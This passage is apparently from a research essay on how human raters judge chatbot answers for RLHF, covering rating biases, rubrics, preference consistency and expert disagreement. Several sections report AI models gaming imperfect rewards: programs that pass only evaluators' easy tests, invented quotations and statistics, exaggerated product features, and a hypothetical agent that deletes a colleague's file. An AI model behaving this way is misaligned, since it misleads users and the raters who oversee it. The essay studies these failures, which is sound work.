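Another group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers, and their scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Confidence may raise scores, better answers may also sound more confident, or both. The comparison of errors is stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately changed the tone, but it relies on verdicts from the same researchers who designed the experiment. The models, such as Llama 2, are also long out of date. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, but that gives raters more reason to trust a confident tone, even when the answer is wrong.

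Yang and colleagues provide newer evidence on length from 51 lawyers, who judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. The researchers had instructed an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write the answers to three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two answers, they preferred the one written to the higher level 66.9 per cent of the time.

However, the better answers were usually longer. The researchers therefore rewrote the weaker answer in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimated that about two-thirds of the original above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. If this applies to all the comparisons, length accounts for about 11 of the 17 percentage points above chance, and without it the lawyers would have chosen the better answer about 56 per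 cent of the time.

The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. It also cannot separate bias from sound judgement, because a legal answer that covers more exceptions is often both longer and better. The lawyers' speed suggests that they used some shortcuts. The median comparison took 1 minute 55 seconds, although the researchers had allowed 20 minutes. Each lawyer compared the same three answers in three pairs, so a set would take just under six minutes at that pace. Someone who reads 240 words a minute could read three answers of about 460 words in that time, but would have no time left to read the source documents.

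*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons between 116 models from Compar:IA, a French website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Bold text had the strongest link with winning of any formatting feature. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19 per cent higher odds of winning, equivalent to a rise from a 50 per cent chance to about 54 per cent.

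This effect is modest and correlational. The researchers adjusted for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting, but answers with bold text may also have differed in content. The voters were website visitors rather than paid raters, so they had no guidelines or quota.

Order made no measurable difference in the same data. The answer labelled A won 49.94 per cent of the votes that weren't ties, which is close enough to half to be chance. Paid raters, who may do many comparisons in a row, could still click on one side out of habit, but these votes don't support that idea.

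Lambert notes that length and formatting habits are easier to detect and reduce during training than flattery. A program can count words and bold phrases, but judging whether praise is deserved requires looking at the user's work. Confident tone is probably also hard to correct, because a developer who penalised all confidence would penalise confident answers that were right.

### Grading against a rubric

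When a rater grades against a rubric, someone else has already done much of the thinking at the top of the decision ladder. Legal experts wrote the rubrics that Yang and colleagues used, and other experts reviewed them. Each rubric lists points for particular elements of structure, style and substance, and deductions for faults such as invented facts. The rater has to find each element in the answer and decide whether it meets the criterion.

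In the paracetamol example, even a hurried rater would notice the important difference if the rubric included the criterion "warns that the drink may contain paracetamol". Answer A would score higher on a rubric that covered only tone, layout and practical tips, however carefully the rater applied it.

Rubrics did poorly in the lawyers' experiment. Grading one answer with a rubric took a median of 4 minutes 44 seconds, more than twice as long as comparing two answers. The scores ranked the higher-quality answer first only 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. About three-quarters of the time, two answers of different quality got the same points on a criterion. Perhaps the rubrics listed things that both good and mediocre answers contained, while the answers differed in depth and judgement.

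This is not enough to reject rubrics in general, because the experiment covered only one profession and the experts hadn't written these rubrics to separate the researchers' three levels of quality. The result of 54.2 per cent is close to the 56 per cent that comparisons would have achieved after adjusting for length, although the researchers didn't make the same adjustment to the rubric scores. Rubrics also let a developer see which criterion an answer failed, while a preference shows only which answer lost.

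### Writing the rubric

Rubric writers have to decide how to judge answers that don't exist yet. On one Mercor project described in Dzieza's feature, contractors wrote questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. On some projects, contractors also write out each step of their reasoning in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

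Rubric writers spend most of their time at the top of the decision ladder, predicting how answers could go wrong and which faults would matter. Their own ideal answer can mislead them. For example, a writer who solves a tax problem one way may write criteria that penalise an equally good method, and raters who follow the rubric will then reject sound answers. A writer can also leave out a danger because it seems too obvious to mention.

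AI laboratories sometimes want rubrics only for problems that their models cannot yet solve. Mercor's contractors call these problems "stumpers". They are hard to write because models fail in unexpected places. A model that can pass an advanced physics exam may tell someone to change trains between two lines that never meet. The requirement also gives writers a reason to make their rubrics too strict, since an unfair criterion can make a good answer look like a failure. Someone with the right expertise has to read the answer as well as its score to tell a real stumper from a bad rubric.

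### Reading the record of an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages. Some Mercor teams prepare tests for agents by playing the staff of an invented company. They create a hundred or more emails, presentations and forecasts, which another team uses to write tasks that a model working inside the simulated company fails. To judge the result properly, a rater needs to read the steps the agent took as well as what it produced.

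Suppose an agent writes a forecast for the board of a fictional mining company, and the record of its work has 200 steps of about 100 words each. Reading the record once at 240 words a minute would take about 83 minutes. Data companies ban AI tools, so the rater cannot have a chatbot summarise it. A rater who reads only the forecast and the agent's closing message to save time may approve a good forecast without noticing that the agent deleted a colleague's file to make it.

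Even raters who read everything can blame the wrong step. If the agent opens last year's price list at step 12, the total can be wrong even though every later calculation is correct. A rater who looks only for the most visible fault will mark the total, but tracing the error back and marking step 12 is more useful to a developer who wants to train the agent on individual steps.

These difficulties are predictions from the structure of the task, and measuring how often they cause errors would require experiments. The record also gives the rater some evidence that someone judging a single chatbot answer lacks. If the agent reports that it checked the forecast against the company's accounts, the rater can look for the step where it opened them.

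## Do ratings record a judgement the rater really holds?

Raters have to submit a verdict on every task they accept, even when they have no opinion about the answers. Developers usually treat that verdict as a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this assumption often fails, and that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they are more worried about vague or moral questions, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

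Their argument comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave answers that hardly correlated. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer just to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Later researchers found that survey results can change a lot when the form includes an "I don't know" option.

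### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so different wording could change the answer. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or in how the rater did it, such as misreading the scale. A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes, although it may not be firm.

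The examples below come from PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people talked with chatbots and scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 100. In each row, one person scored the same reply more than once.

| Type | Reply | Scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly greeting in answer to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
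| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet firm | A reply agreeing with a user's view of people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 | Use for training |

Four consistency tests help to tell the types apart. A researcher can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the answers, or compare a rater's verdicts on different items about the same value. A rater's score on the first test is the share of repeated items they answer the same way, so someone who picks between two answers at random will score about 0.5. In this scheme, changes over time suggest a non-attitude, changes with wording suggest a constructed preference, and changes with answer order suggest satisficing, which time pressure can encourage.

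The tests show only raters' behaviour, not what they think. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores, so they had to separate the two by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

### Scores for similar items

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their argument on PRISM and on *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20 per cent), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent).

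The PRISM figure overstates the problem. In 71 of the 136 cases the prompt or the reply differed, so the different scores may have been justified. Only 44 cases involved the same prompt, reply and model. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference.

Most of the non-attitudes were about small talk such as greetings and thanks, and the rest were about factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved moral or political content, and the researchers classed none of those as non-attitudes. The findings are therefore weak support for an argument about difficult value judgements. The researchers also examined only inconsistent cases, so the results don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

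PluriHarms provides better evidence that wording affects ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. Raters scored the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. Carelessness could explain some of these gaps, although the researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

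### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but the appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the difference between the average scores of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only half as much, 6.6 points.

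To study majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted scores above 50 as "harmful". Drawing panels only from consistent raters, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent). Drawing them only from inconsistent raters changed it on 11 (7.3 per cent). The 18.6 per cent seems to come from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily, and Ghafouri and colleagues report no comparison with removing half the raters at random.

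There is also a problem with how they measured inconsistency here. Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, so they compared each rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy:

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

A ratio of 1 means that scores within a theme are no more alike than scores picked at random. But a rater can look inconsistent on this measure by scoring severe prompts differently from mild ones. Suppose there are two prompts about privacy and two about cruelty to animals, and each pair has one mild and one severe prompt. Ana gives both privacy prompts 10 and both animal prompts 90, so her ratio is 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. Ben gives both mild prompts 10 and both severe prompts 90. His ratio is 1.5, because every theme contains a 10 and a 90, while only two-thirds of random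 pairs do. The real analysis used themes with at least five prompts, but those prompts also varied in severity.

Filtering also changes whose views count. Raters who were more inconsistent by this measure tended to find the prompts less harmful (a correlation of −0.65). They may lack stable views and underestimate harm, or they may judge case by case and be more permissive, in which case removing them leaves a stricter panel. Age, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter doesn't obviously exclude a demographic group, though it could still exclude people who share a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

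### Asking the same people again

A more direct test is to give people the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. They repeated 74 per cent of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59 per cent of those marked "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this difference could be chance. They were judging answers to their own questions, so their preferences should have been firmer than those of a rater guessing what a stranger wants.

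Two different explanations fit the 68 per cent. Raters may have had fixed preferences for 36 per cent of the choices and chosen at random for the rest, matching by luck half the time (36 + 32 = 68). Or every choice may have reflected a weak but real preference, with raters picking the answer they favoured 80 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Both calculations ignore the option of choosing a tie the second time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on weak preferences can be defensible. The Bradley-Terry formula also suits weak preferences, because it treats each choice as probabilistic. So a rater who changes their mind may still have given the developer useful information.

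A rater's written reasons don't prove that a preference is real. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between short AI answers and explain some of their choices. In four of each person's 20 comparisons, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People failed to point out the swap 91 per cent of the time. One person had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. After the swap, this person praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

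Wu's experiment shows that people can write plausible reasons for a verdict they never gave. Compulsory comments like those on Project Lily are therefore weak evidence that a rater holds the view recorded in the score. But Wu made the swap after people had chosen, so their original choices may still have reflected real judgements. Some participants gave reasons that matched their original answer without mentioning the swap, and 40 per cent showed some awareness of it.

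### How the form shapes the answer

If a rating form has no tie option, a rater who is indifferent still has to record a preference. Raters use ties when they can. Of the judgements kept for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 18 per cent were ties.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar problem with AI judges. Two OpenAI models gave pairs of answers nearly equal scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When the models had to pick a winner, they often picked a different one if asked again. People may behave differently, but the experiment shows how a forced choice can make a tiny difference look decisive.

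Scores and direct choices can also conflict. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people would choose one gamble over another, yet put a higher price on the one they had rejected. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover looked for similar conflicts in ratings of AI answers. Some crowdworkers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and others chose between two answers or called them equal. The scores and choices disagreed on 59 per cent of 500 pairs. Usually one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners for only 14 per cent of all pairs.

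Bansal and colleagues used different people for the two methods, 13 for each, so ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of the conflict. They compared one person's choice with the majority of three others using the same method, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Scoring the two methods against each other by the same rule gives 63.1 per cent, so people using different methods agreed about as well as people using the same one. The method may still have had some effect, because each method's result combined three people's answers and should have been steadier than one person's.

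No study found by December 2026 had the same people both score chatbot answers and choose between them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this with AI judges. The most consistent judge, GPT-5-Chat, gave matching results for 78 per cent of easy pairs but 42 per cent of hard ones, where both answers were good.

The form of the rating can affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on choices and another on scores, using AI-made ratings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results directly, the model trained on choices raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the gains were about 4 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on scores. A company that used only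 one of these tests could draw the wrong conclusion about its training method.

Vague words cause a different problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. If a user has just failed an exam, one rater may prefer a sympathetic reply and another a study plan. Each could repeat their own verdict every time and so pass the consistency tests, even though they were answering different questions. To detect this, a company would have to interview raters about what "helpful" means to them, or ask about sympathy and practical advice separately.

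### Whose judgement should a rating record?

Raters also need to know whose standard to apply. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT left it unclear whether raters should follow company policy, community standards or their own views.

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can be extensions of the designers, applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority to help decide how the model should behave, because they represent the public. Designers should then respect the decision even if they disagree.

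Suppose a user asks a chatbot to quote a line from a popular song that contains an offensive word. Ten raters judge whether quoting it is offensive, and four say yes.

| Role of the raters | Meaning of the four votes | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension, where company policy allows such quotations | Four mistakes | Correct them |
| Evidence about a community's views | A sign that many people may be offended | Keep the proportion |
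| Authority | A minority in a legitimate vote | Apply a fair voting rule, perhaps with protection for minorities |

Inter-rater agreement and gold questions suit the policy question and factual questions, such as whether a medicine's dose is correct, because these have right answers. But if the company wants to know what the public thinks, removing the four dissenting raters discards the information it was paying for.

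The raters' role also affects whether their ratings should reflect their own preferences. A rater may like emojis but mark them down because the guidelines say so. This is correct for a rater acting as an extension of the company, because the score is meant to record the company's preference. But the score would hide the rater's own opinion if the company wanted to know what they thought as a member of the public. Ghafouri and colleagues' argument is therefore most damaging when companies present ratings as human values, and less so when raters apply a detailed policy.

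Coyne gives examples of developers using raters in different roles. OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote that it was aligning the model to "our preferences", and tested whether applicants agreed with its judgements. Anthropic's 2022 team let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this as using raters for evidence. Mixing the roles can undermine the work, for example if a company seeks a range of opinions and then dismisses raters who disagree with its staff. Coyne recommends using different processes for different questions, so that designers decide the chatbot's tone, qualified people check facts, and a representative panel decides how it handles political controversies.

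Authority is the hardest role to justify. Coyne says it requires a random or representative group of raters and a company willing to be bound by their decisions. Professionals recruited for their expertise through brokers like Mercor don't represent the public. Coyne also warns that a company could claim to follow its raters' judgement while keeping control, which would make it seem less responsible for harm than it is.

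### When people really do disagree

Li and colleagues argue that disagreement about harm often reflects people's values and experience, so developers shouldn't average it away. In their data, people who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. AI models also predicted a person's scores better when adapted to that person. This suggests that the differences weren't just random, although some people may simply use higher numbers than others.

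Raters' personal traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in scores, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3 per cent. Li and colleagues reply that traits could never explain much of the total, because most of the variation was between prompts. Even so, a company couldn't use a rater's age or politics to tell whether an unusual score was sincere or careless.

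Asking the same ten people about the song again a month later would give better evidence. If the same four were offended, the disagreement would be real, although it could be about the meaning of "offensive" as well as about values. If three people had changed their minds in each direction, the result would still be six to four, but many of the individual verdicts would mean little. A developer who asked each person only once couldn't tell these situations apart.

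Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job. The repeats would identify raters who answer at random, as long as each rater saw at least 15 to 20 repeated items. Finding the questions on which nobody has a stable view would require repeating each item more times.

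## Can raters spot a wrong answer that looks right?

Raters can be consistent but wrong, so to measure how often they miss a fault, researchers need tasks whose answers they know and the raters don't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and also tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to notice.

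### Judging answers with a known solution

In the reading task, a language model received a question about a long passage, along with two possible answers. It picked one and wrote an argument for it. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection in which several readers without a time limit had determined the correct answers. Evaluators saw the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

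In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed every test that came with the problem, an average of 34 per problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task through the freelance site Upwork, and kept 35 after a training round that removed those who were often wrong or simply agreed with the model. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. For the programming task they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10.

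The evaluators had a direct financial reason to be accurate. In the reading task, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so someone who always used the full three minutes would earn between $30 and $60 an hour. For a fully confident verdict on a program, they earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

The raters judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. The other used a reward model based on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions.

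| Result | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs that evaluators approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after RLHF, even though it barely changed how often the outputs were correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it is the fairest comparison of how convincing the mistakes were.

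The evaluators worked just as hard on the trained model's answers. They used the whole three minutes on the reading task for both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF (71 to 90 per cent, depending on the setup), so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. However, the programming result comes from only ten people and only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

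Evaluators had three minutes for the reading task, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), which would take more than 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had to search for the relevant part and hope that the model had not quoted selectively.

### How training exploits a weak check

In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests for each program, all with simple inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded the programming model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests in the collection. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator's verdicts and another's.

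Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 30 are correct, 20 are wrong but pass both easy tests, and 50 fail. A rater who relies on the easy tests approves 20 of the 70 wrong programs, or 29 per cent. Training rewards every program that passes, including the wrong ones. If handling simple cases is easier to learn than solving the whole problem, the trained model could write 30 correct programs, 45 wrong ones that pass, and 25 that fail. The same rater, using the same tests, would then approve 45 of the 70 wrong programs, or 64 per cent.

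In a similar case from the experiment, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test, so the evaluator would have approved only the worse program.

Training also removed signs that evaluators had relied on. Wrong programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators depended even more on their few tests. In the reading task, the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing quotations and statistics. It also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

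This effect, which Wen and colleagues call unintended sophistry, doesn't require a model that intends to deceive anyone. They also trained models with a reward for outputs that were actually correct, and had people evaluate the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning as such.

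Made-up references are a simple example of the same mechanism. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the references to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that collecting preferences usually leaves out this laborious step. If raters like references but never open them, their ratings give a reward model no basis for scoring a real reference above an invented one.

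### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), reports that during training the program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before the reading model saw it. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and in about 87 per cent of cases the passages didn't. The reading model could therefore do little but guess. The reward models saw no passage at all, so they could score only how plausible the argument sounded.

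When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounted for most of the improvement.

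Wen's team replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (2025). They argued that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. But the original paper didn't mention either choice and presented its training as standard practice.

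The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it weakens the findings about people much less. The evaluators had the full passage, and even before RLHF they approved more than 40 per cent of the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether the mistakes their improved model still made were unusually convincing. They also tested only the general reward model on the reading task. In programming, the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this and the limit on program length explained most of the effect.

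The dispute also supports the work analysis's prediction that raters will approve false claims when the source is missing. A reward model without the passage is like a rater who cannot open a cited report. When the reward model had access to the passage, training made the answers more accurate.

The models in both studies are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates don't apply to current chatbots. Wen and colleagues also studied only two kinds of task, never varied the time limit or the evaluators' skill, and asked only whether an output was correct.

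### Ratings given before anyone acts on the advice

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar gap between ratings and usefulness with a chatbot that advised customers choosing between three products. The chatbot had a table of prices and features, but customers had to rely on its description. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three had it, but a chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation said that two did.

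The researchers scored how well each customer's choice turned out. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have done better to buy nothing.

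Liang and colleagues then delayed the rating until the customer had learnt something about the result of the purchase. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and the score. The results were simulated and could be inaccurate, but the simulation didn't depend on what the chatbot had told the customer, so exaggerating a product's features could no longer improve the rating.

An AI model also played the customers and raters during training, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about human raters. In a later test of the finished chatbots, real people made better purchases and were more satisfied when they used the one trained on delayed ratings. For a human rater judging advice about ibuprofen, the equivalent would be a short account of what would probably happen to someone who followed each answer.

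### How far does expertise help?

Paying professionals to judge outputs should reduce mistakes that come from ignorance, but the improvement in ratings is hard to measure. Professional work rarely has an answer key like the tests in APPS, so researchers usually report how often experts agree. When two experts disagree about which of two answers is better, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong.

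Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe OpenAI's test of AI models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals from each field compared a model's work with a human expert's, such as a legal memo or a slide presentation, without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average. To measure agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a number, with 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and averaged this over pairs of graders:

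agreement = 1 − |first grader's verdict − second grader's verdict|

Agreement was 70.8 per cent. Two graders who chose winners at random would agree 50 per cent of the time on this measure, or about 56 per cent if they also called a third of the comparisons ties. So professionals with plenty of time agreed more often than chance, but far from always. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from an expert's. As models improve, even specialists will probably agree less about which piece of work is better.

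This level of care is too expensive for most training data. At the median advertised rate of $90 an hour, one such comparison costs many times as much as an ordinary one. OpenAI used nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model for the 220 tasks in the public part of GDPval. At the same rate, these would cost about $178,000 per model, though OpenAI may have paid its graders more or less.

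Doctors also disagree about chatbot answers. In HealthBench, another OpenAI test, doctors decide whether a chatbot's answer to a health question meets a specific criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 doctors. The doctors disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases, nearly all of which had just two graders.

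The doctors agreed on the other 77.5 per cent of cases, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. They marked the criterion as met 77 per cent of the time, and two people who ticked "met" at random that often would agree on about 65 per cent of cases. The doctors rarely disagreed about clearly good answers and disagreed much more often about borderline ones, although the way the researchers measured quality makes part of this pattern inevitable.

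Choosing different doctors would probably not have reduced disagreement much. Differences in strictness between doctors explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual doctors, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. Doctors also didn't agree more on cases in their own specialty, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases they had graded.

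Some of the disagreement may arise because individual raters are inconsistent. No doctor in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so its data can't measure this. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

### When experts begin close to chance

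Judging research proposals is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. *TASTE* measured agreement between raters who had not discussed the proposals with each other.

Before discussion, the experts preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, which was 49 per cent afterwards. But agreement on judgements made with strong confidence rose from 59 to 68 per cent. The final test keeps only confident judgements made after discussion, in which the two scores differed by at least two points. On these 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would match the labels 77 per cent of the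 time.

The 77 per cent figure comes from the cases on which experts were most likely to agree, so it shouldn't be generalised to all research proposals. It also often combines scores from two people who had each seen only one of the proposals. Baig and colleagues give a more direct figure of 83 per cent in their announcement of *TASTE*, but only for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

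A reader of the announcement objected that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. More time might have improved their judgements and those of Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Laypeople didn't judge the same items in any of these three studies of professionals, so the studies don't show how much the professionals' expertise helped.

### Three causes, three remedies

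A rater may miss a fault because they lack knowledge, lack the means to check, or face a question with no settled answer. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep the deposit to pay for repainting, and the chatbot says yes. Any of these three problems could make the rater's rating of that answer unreliable, but each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Rater's situation | Likely to help | Unlikely to help |
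|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Doesn't know that the law limits such deductions | A rater who knows housing law | A second rater with the same gap |
| Lack of means to check | Knows the law but can't see the tenancy agreement that the answer quotes | The agreement, and time to read it | A more senior lawyer |
| No settled answer | Knows that courts have ruled both ways | Credit for answers that explain the uncertainty | A stricter gold question |

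An AI model sorted the reasons why researchers had disagreed in the transcripts from *TASTE*. In 9 per cent of cases, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier research. In 23 per cent, they had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations, and often only an experiment could show who was right. In another 21 per cent, they disagreed about how much a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality should count, which no experiment could settle.

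The three causes don't explain every case. In 17 per cent of cases, one of the two researchers had misread the proposal, and in 6 per cent both found the text confusing. Clearer writing or a second reading would help more here than expertise or extra sources. Talking to a colleague can also expose a misreading.

Companies can address gaps in raters' knowledge by sending tasks to people with the right background and letting raters skip those they don't understand. Some raters report getting tasks they had no training for. But the reading evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment needed no specialist knowledge, because the passage contained everything required. Hiring evaluators with more expertise would have done little to make up for the three-minute limit.

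HealthBench provides the best evidence for giving raters better ways to check answers. A separate group of doctors had labelled some prompts by type of uncertainty. Doctors disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases when the prompt was ambiguous or left out information that someone could have supplied, but on only 13.2 per cent when there was no uncertainty. Test designers could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by adding the missing facts about the patient. But the labels explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain.

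Nobody can add the missing facts to real user conversations, so the guidelines should explain when a good response is to ask the user for them. Raters can check other claims if they have the source, enough time to use it and, for programs, more tests than they would write themselves. An AI critic, a model that points out possible faults, could also help them find the relevant passage or line.

In HealthBench, when the medical evidence was uncertain but the prompt was complete, doctors disagreed on 13.4 per cent of cases, almost exactly as often as when nothing was uncertain. This is probably because they were judging the chatbot's answer, not settling the medical question. Two doctors who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer should mention both. This explanation fits the finding that, of the seven groups of criteria, doctors disagreed least about those on hedging,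 or how an answer expresses uncertainty.

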